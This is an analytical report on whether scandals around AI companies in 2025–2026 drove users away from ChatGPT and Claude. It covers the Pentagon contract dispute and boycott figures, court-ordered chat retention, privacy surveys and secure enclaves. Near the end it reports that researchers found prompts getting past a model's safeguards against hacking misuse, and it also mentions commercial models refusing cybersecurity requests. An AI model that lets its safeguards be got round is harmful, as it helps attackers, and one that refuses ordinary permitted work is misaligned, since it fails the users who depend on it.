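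Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own. He also pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and formalized it on March 3.

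OpenAI's contract permitted "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that its safeguards were stronger than limits that exist only on paper because it would keep its own filters on, involve staff with security clearances, and run the models in the cloud so that nobody could install them in a weapon.

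Critics focused on surveillance. The contract limited monitoring of Americans' "private information", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, the gap Amodei had described. On March 2 OpenAI published new wording that covers purchased data, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new text bans intentional surveillance and deliberate tracking, but it does less to address Anthropic's concern during the negotiations that an AI system might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

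The backlash changed the contract within three days but did not end it. Similarly, WhatsApp users won a delay in 2021, but the policy stayed the same. People posted angry messages and deleted the ChatGPT app at the same time, so it is hard to tell which influenced Altman.

### What QuitGPT counted

The QuitGPT boycott campaign began before the contract. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* dates it to early February, when it urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app. Its first complaint was about political donations. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on elections.

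Financial News (2026) reported that the boycott's organizers claimed 700,000 participants by February 17, ten days before the Pentagon contract. On March 2, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported a claim of more than 1.5 million. That total included anyone who had canceled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the campaign's website, so it is weak evidence of how many people had stopped using ChatGPT. Nearly half of the claimed participants had joined before the contract.

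The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. A week later, Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, wrote that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch to another model. The newsletter psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, later credited the campaign with more than four million canceled subscriptions. These accounts counted people who had only shared a post as having canceled. Four million cancellations would be 8% of the 50 million subscribers OpenAI had in late February, and most ChatGPT users had no subscription to cancel.

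The campaign drew some people to a demonstration outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on March 3. The campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

### The first weekend

The most quoted figures come from Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Each percentage in the table is relative to the previous day.

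| United States | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

On Friday, when the news was mostly about Anthropic's refusal and Trump's attack on the company, downloads of both Claude and ChatGPT rose. On Saturday, once OpenAI's contract was public, Claude's downloads rose again while ChatGPT's fell. This difference is the best evidence that the contract itself drove people's choices, because slower changes, such as competition from Gemini, would not reverse the rise in ChatGPT's downloads overnight.

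Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, and over the four days to March 3 they averaged three times their level in the previous month. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, which could still be small. If 60 million Americans had the app and 0.1% of them, or 60,000 people, deleted it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would mean 237,000 deletions on Saturday, or 0.4% of users. Four days at triple the usual rate would mean 480,000 deletions on top of the normal 240,000, so ChatGPT would have lost an extra 0.8% of its American app users because of the contract. If the ordinary rate were twice as high, the loss would be 1.6%. Some of those people would have reinstalled the app later or carried on using the website.

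That rough range fits the change in usage. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but part of that drop was probably the usual weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school. Compared with a week earlier, daily users were down only 2%.

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, up from 124th a month before. The chart covers only Apple's devices, and an app can top it without having the most downloads. On the Sunday, ChatGPT had 312,210 US downloads and Claude had 185,510, according to Similarweb figures in Digiday's *In graphic detail*. Claude first passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads on Monday, March 2, by Sensor Tower's count. On Google's Android store that day, Claude was fifth and ChatGPT second.

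ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times as large as Claude's. If one ChatGPT user in a hundred had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% and ChatGPT's would have shrunk by 1%. For the same reason, Signal could have record growth in 2021 without visible damage to WhatsApp.

### Uninstalls and user growth through the spring

ChatGPT was back in first place in the App Store by mid-March, ahead of Claude and Gemini, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal*. Uninstalls were still elevated in April. Futurism reported Sensor Tower data showing that they were up 413% in March and 132% in April compared with the same months of 2025.

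Those increases overstate the anger because ChatGPT had many more users than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) put its weekly users at just under 400 million in January 2025, growing by about 50 million a month. That implies roughly 500 million in March 2025 and 550 million in April, compared with the 900 million OpenAI announced in late February 2026. That growth would have raised uninstalls by about 80% in March and 65% in April even if users were no more likely to delete the app. Adjusted for growth, the uninstall rate was nearly three times the previous year's in March 2026 and about 1.4 times in April. The adjustment is crude because it applies worldwide user totals to app deletions, but most of the excess had gone within two months.

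Year-over-year growth in ChatGPT's monthly users fell from 168% in January 2026 to 78% in April, according to AIChief's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, which reprints a report by The Verge. The figures are evidence that ChatGPT was gaining few users, which could happen with or without a boycott. If ChatGPT had held steady at 900 million weekly users over those months, its annual growth would have fallen from 125% to 64%, because its user count rose so fast in early 2025.

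In *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the contract while Anthropic's "went way up". He also spoke of millions of users migrating toward Claude, which is consistent with OpenAI's flat numbers if most of them kept ChatGPT or if new users replaced those who left. McCarthy thought the controversy had drawn new attention to AI assistants in general. His study tracked app use only up to December 2025, so his remarks on the boycott are informed observations rather than findings of the study.

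The only figures from a random sample of the public come from three surveys by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, which asked American adults what AI services they had used in the past week.

| Survey dates, 2026 | Adults surveyed | Share who had used Claude | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3–5 | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| March 13–15 | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
| April 3–5 | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

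Claude was the only service with a statistically significant upward trend, and it was barely significant (p = 0.0448 on a one-sided test). The trend is no longer significant after correcting for the ten services tested. Each survey included only 50 to 90 Claude users and did not ask why they used it. The first survey began after the decisive weekend, so there is no measure of how many people used Claude before the contract.

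Even so, the surveys indicate the scale of the shift. A rise of 1.4 percentage points is about 3.7 million American adults, who were apparently still using Claude a month later. In Epoch AI's poll from late 2025, about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week. If all 3.7 million had given up ChatGPT for Claude, ChatGPT would have lost about 4% of its weekly users in the United States. Including earlier gains over the weekend would raise that estimate, but excluding the probably large number of people who kept both would lower it. In Zou's June survey, ChatGPT was still the most common main assistant by a wide margin.

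### Subscribers who kept one service or both

Data on paying customers better show how many people left for good. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who let the firm read their emailed receipts. Of 40,857 people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude on December 31, 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later, compared with 72.5% of 2,439 people who paid for both.

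By June 30, about two thirds of the people who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude still did. Another 24.7% had kept only Claude, about five times the 5.0% who had kept only ChatGPT, and the remaining 3% or so had dropped both.

Under 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the panel were also paying for Claude in December. They had already decided, two months before the contract, that Claude was worth the money. More than nine in ten of the panel members who stopped paying for ChatGPT had not been paying for Claude in December. Some may have subscribed to Claude later, and others may have gone back to the free version of ChatGPT. YipitData gives no figures for an earlier half-year, so we can't tell whether losing a fifth of subscribers in six months was unusual. The firm may also have missed some cancellations, which would make ChatGPT's retention look better than it was.

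The use of several AI providers at once is clearer among companies. Digiday reported figures from Ramp, which has data on its customers' purchases. Among organizations that paid for generative AI in March 2026, 84% used OpenAI and 56% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both. Anthropic's share had almost doubled in a year, from 29%, while OpenAI's had slipped by only 2%. Anthropic gained business customers mainly by becoming their second supplier.

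### Advertising, Gemini and Claude's own releases

ChatGPT was losing share long before February 27. According to Apptopia estimates quoted by 9to5Mac, its share of daily US chatbot users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1%. ChatGPT's loss averaged about two percentage points a month, so a drop in March would need to be well above that before anyone could attribute it to the contract.

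Gemini had the advantage of being built into products people already used. Between August and November 2025, its monthly users grew by about 30%, while ChatGPT's grew by 5%. Before QuitGPT existed, OpenAI had also missed its goal of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT gave people a different reason to dislike it, and Anthropic mocked the decision in commercials during February's Super Bowl. Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before the commercials and entered the top ten for the first time on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, wrote that it stayed there. But Sensor Tower's figures suggest that it had fallen out of the top 20 by February 22, which would mean the effect of the commercials was fading when the Pentagon dispute began. Either way, the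 commercials account for much of Claude's rise from 124th place, and the dispute accounts for the final part of its rise to first.

Claude was improving too. Axios credited several product launches with winning over businesses. Apptopia found that the share of Claude's app users who dropped it fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. People who tried it after the contract may therefore have found a better product than earlier users had, which would raise A in the inequality.

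Anthropic also lowered S by releasing a tool that imports the memory another assistant has built up about a user. Suppose Priya, a teacher, has used ChatGPT for two years, and its memory includes which grades she teaches, how she likes her lesson plans set out, and that one class has a pupil who is hard of hearing. The tool lets her transfer these notes to Claude all at once, instead of explaining each detail again when an answer misses it.

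Sensor Tower thought the tool might partly explain why Claude's in-app subscription revenue jumped 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday. No figures show how many people used it. The tool lets people finish switching while they are still angry about a scandal. Switching back would also be easier if ChatGPT offered the same kind of tool. The tool weakens the prediction in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* that stored memory will tie people to one company.

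### Where the leavers went

Most of the measured movement went to Claude. A little may have gone to Gemini, whose US downloads rose 9% over the same weekend, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%. Both are closed models from large companies. QuitGPT recommended them along with privacy-focused and open-source services such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo, and warned people against Elon Musk's Grok. None of the firms that tracked the surge published figures for the smaller services, so a few tens of thousands of people could have moved to Lumo unnoticed.

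Axios reported that twelve models were ahead of OpenAI's in February on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. The leader came from MiniMax, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. This is poor evidence that the contract pushed users toward open-weight models, because the contract came on the second-to-last day of that month. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly programmers who choose by price and performance, and the models they use there are hosted, not local.

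There is no good evidence that use of local models rose in the weeks after the contract. App and subscription data could hardly detect a rise, since a person who deleted ChatGPT and ran a model on a laptop would disappear from the data. But most people who objected to the contract had little reason to switch to a local model. Claude was enough for them, and a local model would mainly have added privacy, which was not what most of them were angry about.

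What users gained by moving from ChatGPT to Claude depended on what they objected to. Anthropic was already working for the Pentagon. Its terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and Amodei said he still wanted to serve the military with his two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, in place. A user who wanted nothing to do with military AI was therefore no better off with Claude. Someone concerned about surveillance or autonomous weapons could see a difference, since Anthropic had given up a contract over those limits, though OpenAI argued that its own were easier to enforce. Digiday noted that in the same week Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause training of more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety. This does not seem to have deterred the users who were moving to Anthropic because they considered it more principled.

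### The Pentagon as a departing customer

The Pentagon, which had also lost trust in its supplier, made the clearest departure of the episode when it left Claude. Its memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. In the California court case, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The court found that the government's remaining argument was about "trust" and rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism.

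The Pentagon took far longer to leave than Priya did. On March 5 it told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell around September 1. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90% of the classified AI work had moved and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Even with a presidential order, a large budget and a replacement already under contract, the Pentagon needed more than six months. Switching is easy for a person with a chat app but takes much more work for an organization that has built a model into its systems. Not all of the government left, either. The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, by April.

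Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached conflicting results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic provisionally on March 26 and in full on August 27, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation made under the second law (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026), and on September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

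Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. A win would remove the label but would not restore Anthropic's Pentagon work, since Judge Lin's order accepts that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

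## Chats retained, exposed or reused by AI companies

People who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract could move to Claude because Anthropic had made a different choice. Moving to a rival helps less when the complaint is about stored chats, because most assistants store them and the rival may pose the same risk. The company a person leaves also still has everything they typed before. In the inequality for leaving, T is therefore close to zero for a move to a similar rival, but it can be large for a move to a service that cannot read its users' prompts or to a model on the user's own computer. If trust failures push people toward local models at all, privacy failures should have the strongest effect.

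### The court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

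Until then, OpenAI had erased deleted chats within 30 days. Suppose a woman asked ChatGPT about a lump in her breast that June and deleted the conversation the same evening. OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of July. Under the order, OpenAI would instead have moved it to a separate store that a small legal and security team could open.

The order covered developers on standard terms and ChatGPT's free, Plus, Team and Pro plans, so individuals were not exempt even on Pro, the most expensive personal plan. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or businesses with a zero data retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

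OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. Ars Technica's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats* (2025) reported that the company's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the news organizations. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In a separate ruling in November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million de-identified chats, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

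ChatGPT kept growing throughout, from about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 to 700 million in August and 800 million in October, by OpenAI's count. Growth that fast could hide the loss of a few million worried users, so the figures rule out only a large departure. Many users may also have blamed the newspaper or the judge. But a court could give a similar order to any American company that stores chats, which makes this the clearest case for a service that never has readable copies.

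### Shared chats in search results

In July 2025 Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Sharing a chat creates a public web page, which search engines can list unless the page's owner tells them not to. ChatGPT users had to tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable, but some evidently misunderstood this, because their chats included personal details. OpenAI removed the option almost at once and asked search engines to drop the pages. In August Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant. Grok's share button had not warned users that this could happen.

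There is no good evidence that people left either service over the exposed chats, and they had little need to. Only people who had shared chats were exposed, and they could delete the links. OpenAI also quickly reversed course, which removed the cause of complaint before most users had heard of it.

### Anthropic's change to its training terms

Anthropic had told consumers that it did not normally train on their chats. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats unless users declined, and gave them until early October to choose. It would keep chats for five years if users allowed training and 30 days otherwise. The notice had a prominent button to accept, with the training setting already switched on. Business customers were exempt.

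Claude users do not appear to have punished Anthropic for this. A smaller share of app users dropped Claude in February 2026 than in August 2025, and the surge of newcomers after the Pentagon dispute came less than six months after the new terms. Much of that growth may have come from people who had never read the terms.

Trust in the company was also high afterward. In June 2026 Zou asked people to rank the assistants they trusted. Among those who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. Among Claude users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Zou's survey cannot show whether using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it choose it. The first explanation would fit the search experiment, in which people who were paid to use Bing came to rate its privacy more highly without learning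 anything about it.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including ones that play therapists and doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the company would close the service unless a suitable buyer came forward.

Any buyer would want Character.AI's user accounts, which contain the chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that there were more than 21 million accounts in the United States, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The files also held IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to some users. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling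 Kids' Data*, but that did not erase the old chats.

Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to stop Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They said that the company's privacy policy stated it did not sell personal information for money, and that nothing in the proposed deal would make the buyer follow that policy or honor requests to delete data. An earlier filing by the states described a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

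On December 2, Character.AI said that Smirks and Pangs had won the bankruptcy auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that the deal is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". The new owner would run the service, adult users would keep their characters and histories, and no accounts of under-18s would transfer. The court still had to approve the deal, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. It had also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

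There is no reliable count of users who deleted their accounts in those weeks. Leaving would have been hard for the most attached users because no other company has their characters. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may even want the chats transferred to keep the character. The most attached users therefore had the most private material at stake and the highest switching cost S.

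Deleting an account might not undo every use of its contents either. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, accusing it of "retroactively repurposing user data" to improve its language model, according to Mondaq. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale of both the chats and the models until it knew how the company had built the models.

### Unpublished work in the hands of AI companies

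In September 2026, scientists worried about using AI tools on their unpublished discoveries because the companies that make the tools had begun announcing discoveries of their own.

On September 8 OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem with several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began work on September 1 after hearing a rumor that it later connected to the two men. Scientific American noted that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to theirs, although its solution to a related problem, on the Euler equations, was quite different.

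Buckmaster did not accuse OpenAI of using their data. He said he did not know whether it had, and that he got no answer when he asked about training. OpenAI first denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work or looked up any specific user's data, but said it could not rule out the unlikely possibility that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. The next day, it told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* includes both statements.

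The later denial covers the period of the pair's main advance, which Buckmaster dates to August 15, but not the earlier months of their work. The rumor could be useful even if nobody read any prompts, because knowing that a problem has become solvable is a good reason to use a lot of computing power on it. Outsiders cannot check a company's training data, so they have to choose whom to believe.

Anthropic faced a similar complaint that month. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with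 Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carried The New York Times' account of the dispute, in which Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. The claim about training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 terms, which allow training on the chats of consumers who leave the setting on, unless Anthropic meant only the transcripts or models at issue.

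Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the question as whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished discoveries. No survey has measured how many researchers have stopped using them this way, and the available accounts are anecdotes. In *Notes on migrating 35kb prompts away from Anthropic/OpenAI to Self-Hosted Ollama+opencode* (2026), a security blogger who signs himself patrick described moving his coding agents to a model on his own computer because of the Navier–Stokes dispute and because he was tired of commercial models refusing cybersecurity requests.

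His long instructions failed even on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people have. The local model could process only about 65,000 tokens at once, and the instructions took up 14% of that. Within three minutes it was rereading files and redoing finished work. He did not give up, and advised readers to split their instructions into small, single-purpose pieces. So even for a motivated expert, the quality gap A was negative and the switching cost S was days of work.

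In *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the security engineer Micah Lee (2026) urged readers to use open-weight models instead, mainly on political and privacy grounds. He praised the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai but advised against opening an account there, because its coding tool was caught uploading users' source code to Alibaba's cloud without consent. Someone who left OpenAI for Z.ai over privacy could have ended up worse off, like users who left WhatsApp for Telegram's unencrypted chats.

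### What users say privacy is worth

The best figures on how ordinary users weigh these risks come from Zou's survey of Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past month. She recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighted the answers to match the ages and education of AI users in general. Most respondents worried about how companies use their conversations, though few had ever paid for more privacy. Concern was about the same at every age, but the oldest users were half as likely as the youngest to know about training practices.

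To put a price on privacy, Zou ran a discrete-choice experiment, a method that infers what people value from the choices they make between products. Each respondent faced six choices between two imaginary plans and could also refuse both. The plans differed in monthly price and in three features: whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied the features and prices independently at random, so she could separate the effect of each. Her model gives every plan a score:

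**U = β₁·Review + β₂·Training + β₃·Ads + β₄·Price + ε**

Review, Training and Ads show whether the plan has each feature, the β values measure how much each one affects people's choices, and ε covers everything else. People are more likely to choose a plan the higher its score is relative to the other's. Dividing β₁ by β₄ shows that human review put people off as much as a price increase of $11.20 a month, so a $20 plan without human review would be about as popular as an otherwise identical $8.80 plan with it.

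| What users would pay to avoid, per month | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reviewing their conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on their conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These prices help explain the muted response to Anthropic's new terms, since users minded training least. Search exposure and the Character.AI sale raised the prospect of other people reading the chats, which users minded nearly four times as much as training. Zou suggests that users are more bothered by an employer, contractor or government reading their words than by a model learning from them.

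The figures also give a rough estimate of how much worse a local model could be before a typical user would reject it. A local model involves no human review of chats and no company training on them, which together are worth about $14 a month to the average respondent. The total is about $21 if their current assistant also shows sponsored answers. In either case, the typical user would reject a local model that was otherwise worth $25 a month less to them than ChatGPT, even before counting the trouble of setting it up.

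Real demand is probably weaker than this. The choices were hypothetical, so respondents could pick the expensive plan without paying for it, and Zou treats the dollar figures as relative values rather than market prices. She also excluded cases in which people refused both plans, so the results don't show how many people would buy a private one. Price was the most common main reason for a choice (38% of cases). But the averages can hide a minority who care a great deal about privacy. The most concerned users valued avoiding human review at more than $15 and avoiding training at almost $7.

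Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands track how AI assistants mention them. Profound does not sell an assistant, so it has no obvious stake in the privacy results, but it has a commercial interest in the assistant market being important.

### How a cloud service can avoid reading prompts

Someone who wants no company to read their chats does not have to run a model at home. An ordinary cloud service receives the prompt in readable form because the model needs to process it. Confidential computing keeps the prompt hidden from the server's owner even while the model is working on it. It does so with a secure enclave, a part of the server's chips whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. A typical request goes through these steps:

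1. The company publishes the code that will run in the enclave.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code it has actually loaded. Changing even one line changes the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint and a public key whose secret half never leaves the enclave. This is called remote attestation.
4. The user's app checks the chip maker's signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If they differ, it sends nothing.
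5. The app encrypts the prompt with the public key, so only the code in the enclave can unscramble it.
6. The model runs, the enclave encrypts the answer for the user's device, and the server discards both.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute takes the same approach on servers with Apple's own chips. An iPhone sends a request only to servers running software that Apple has listed in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and Apple's staff have no tool for looking inside a running server. Confer, which Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike launched in late 2025, also uses enclaves and keeps the keys to chat histories on users' devices. Lee recommends Tinfoil, which also relies on enclaves, and Maple AI, a more consumer-friendly service that runs its models through Tinfoil.

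Lumo, from the Swiss email company Proton, encrypts the prompt on its way to Proton's servers, which decrypt it to run the model and keep no log. If the user saves the conversation, Proton stores it encrypted with a key that only the user can unlock, so a thief or a court that obtained it would get scrambled text. While the model is answering, though, the user relies on Proton's promise not to look. DuckDuckGo's chat service removes identifying details before passing the prompt to companies such as OpenAI, so those companies can read the prompt without being told who sent it.

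The difference matters most under an order like Judge Wang's. Proton could obey such an order by starting to keep logs, and users might not notice. In 2021 Swiss authorities made it record the IP address of a climate activist who used its email service. An enclave operator would have to change the published code to start logging. That would change the code's fingerprint, and users' apps would refuse to connect unless the company also published the new version.

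Users of enclaves must still trust the chip maker, and publishing the code helps only if someone reads it. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that sign the reports in step 3. Enclaves therefore protect better against curious staff and remote hackers than against a company willing to tamper with its own machines. Lee concedes that they are imperfect but considers them a meaningful improvement on a provider that can see everything.

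### Whether private services take users from local models

Usage figures for these services are scarce, but Zou's survey gives a rough upper limit on their use as main assistants. In the survey, 98.2% of respondents mainly used one of eight well-known assistants, from ChatGPT down to DeepSeek. Everything else, including Lumo, Confer, Maple and every local model, shared the remaining 1.8%. That figure would miss people who use one of these as a second assistant for sensitive questions, and there may be more of them. It also misses people whose iPhones use Private Cloud Compute in the background, since few of them would think of it as an assistant.

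Judging by Lee's and patrick's accounts, a private service could replace a local model for some users but not others. Lee likes the idea of running models on his own hardware, but the smaller GLM model he considers feasible for an individual needs something like a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory. He offers Tinfoil as the way to get similar privacy without the machine. People like him might otherwise have chosen a local model, though many of them could never have afforded the hardware. To protect his ideas, patrick would never run a model on someone else's hardware, so an enclave on a rented server would not satisfy him.

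Price also limits adoption of the private services. Confer launched at $35 a month for unlimited use, compared with $20 for the standard ChatGPT plan. The $15 difference is about what Zou's average respondent said freedom from both human review and training was worth, so a weaker model would make Confer a worse deal for that respondent. Confer also had a free version, limited to 20 messages a day, which might be enough for someone who uses it only for medical or legal questions and keeps ChatGPT for the rest.

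All of the dedicated services except DuckDuckGo's run mainly on open-weight models, because their operators cannot get the weights of GPT or Claude. The growth of these services therefore increases the use of hosted open-weight models, even when customers only want privacy.

Enclaves will probably reach the most people through companies that add them to existing products. Besides Apple, WhatsApp announced enclaves in 2025 for AI features such as summaries of unread messages, and Google announced a similar system for its phones that November. Their users get private processing without reacting to a scandal or choosing a new service, and an iPhone owner whose phone already handles a sensitive request this way has less reason to learn to run a model at home.

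## Withdrawn AI access and disputes over company data

A secure enclave stops an AI company from reading its customers' prompts, but the company can still switch off the model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer because the US government had ordered it to stop serving foreigners. For an organization worried about this kind of reliability failure, T in the inequality for leaving is the expected cost of losing a tool its staff depend on.

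### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing software flaws.

The US government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

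The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If the conclusion is right, the order withdrew a capability that anyone could still get by downloading Kimi K2.7.

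On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the cut-off. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 in late July, when only approved American organizations could use it, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news report.

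In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless coding requests.

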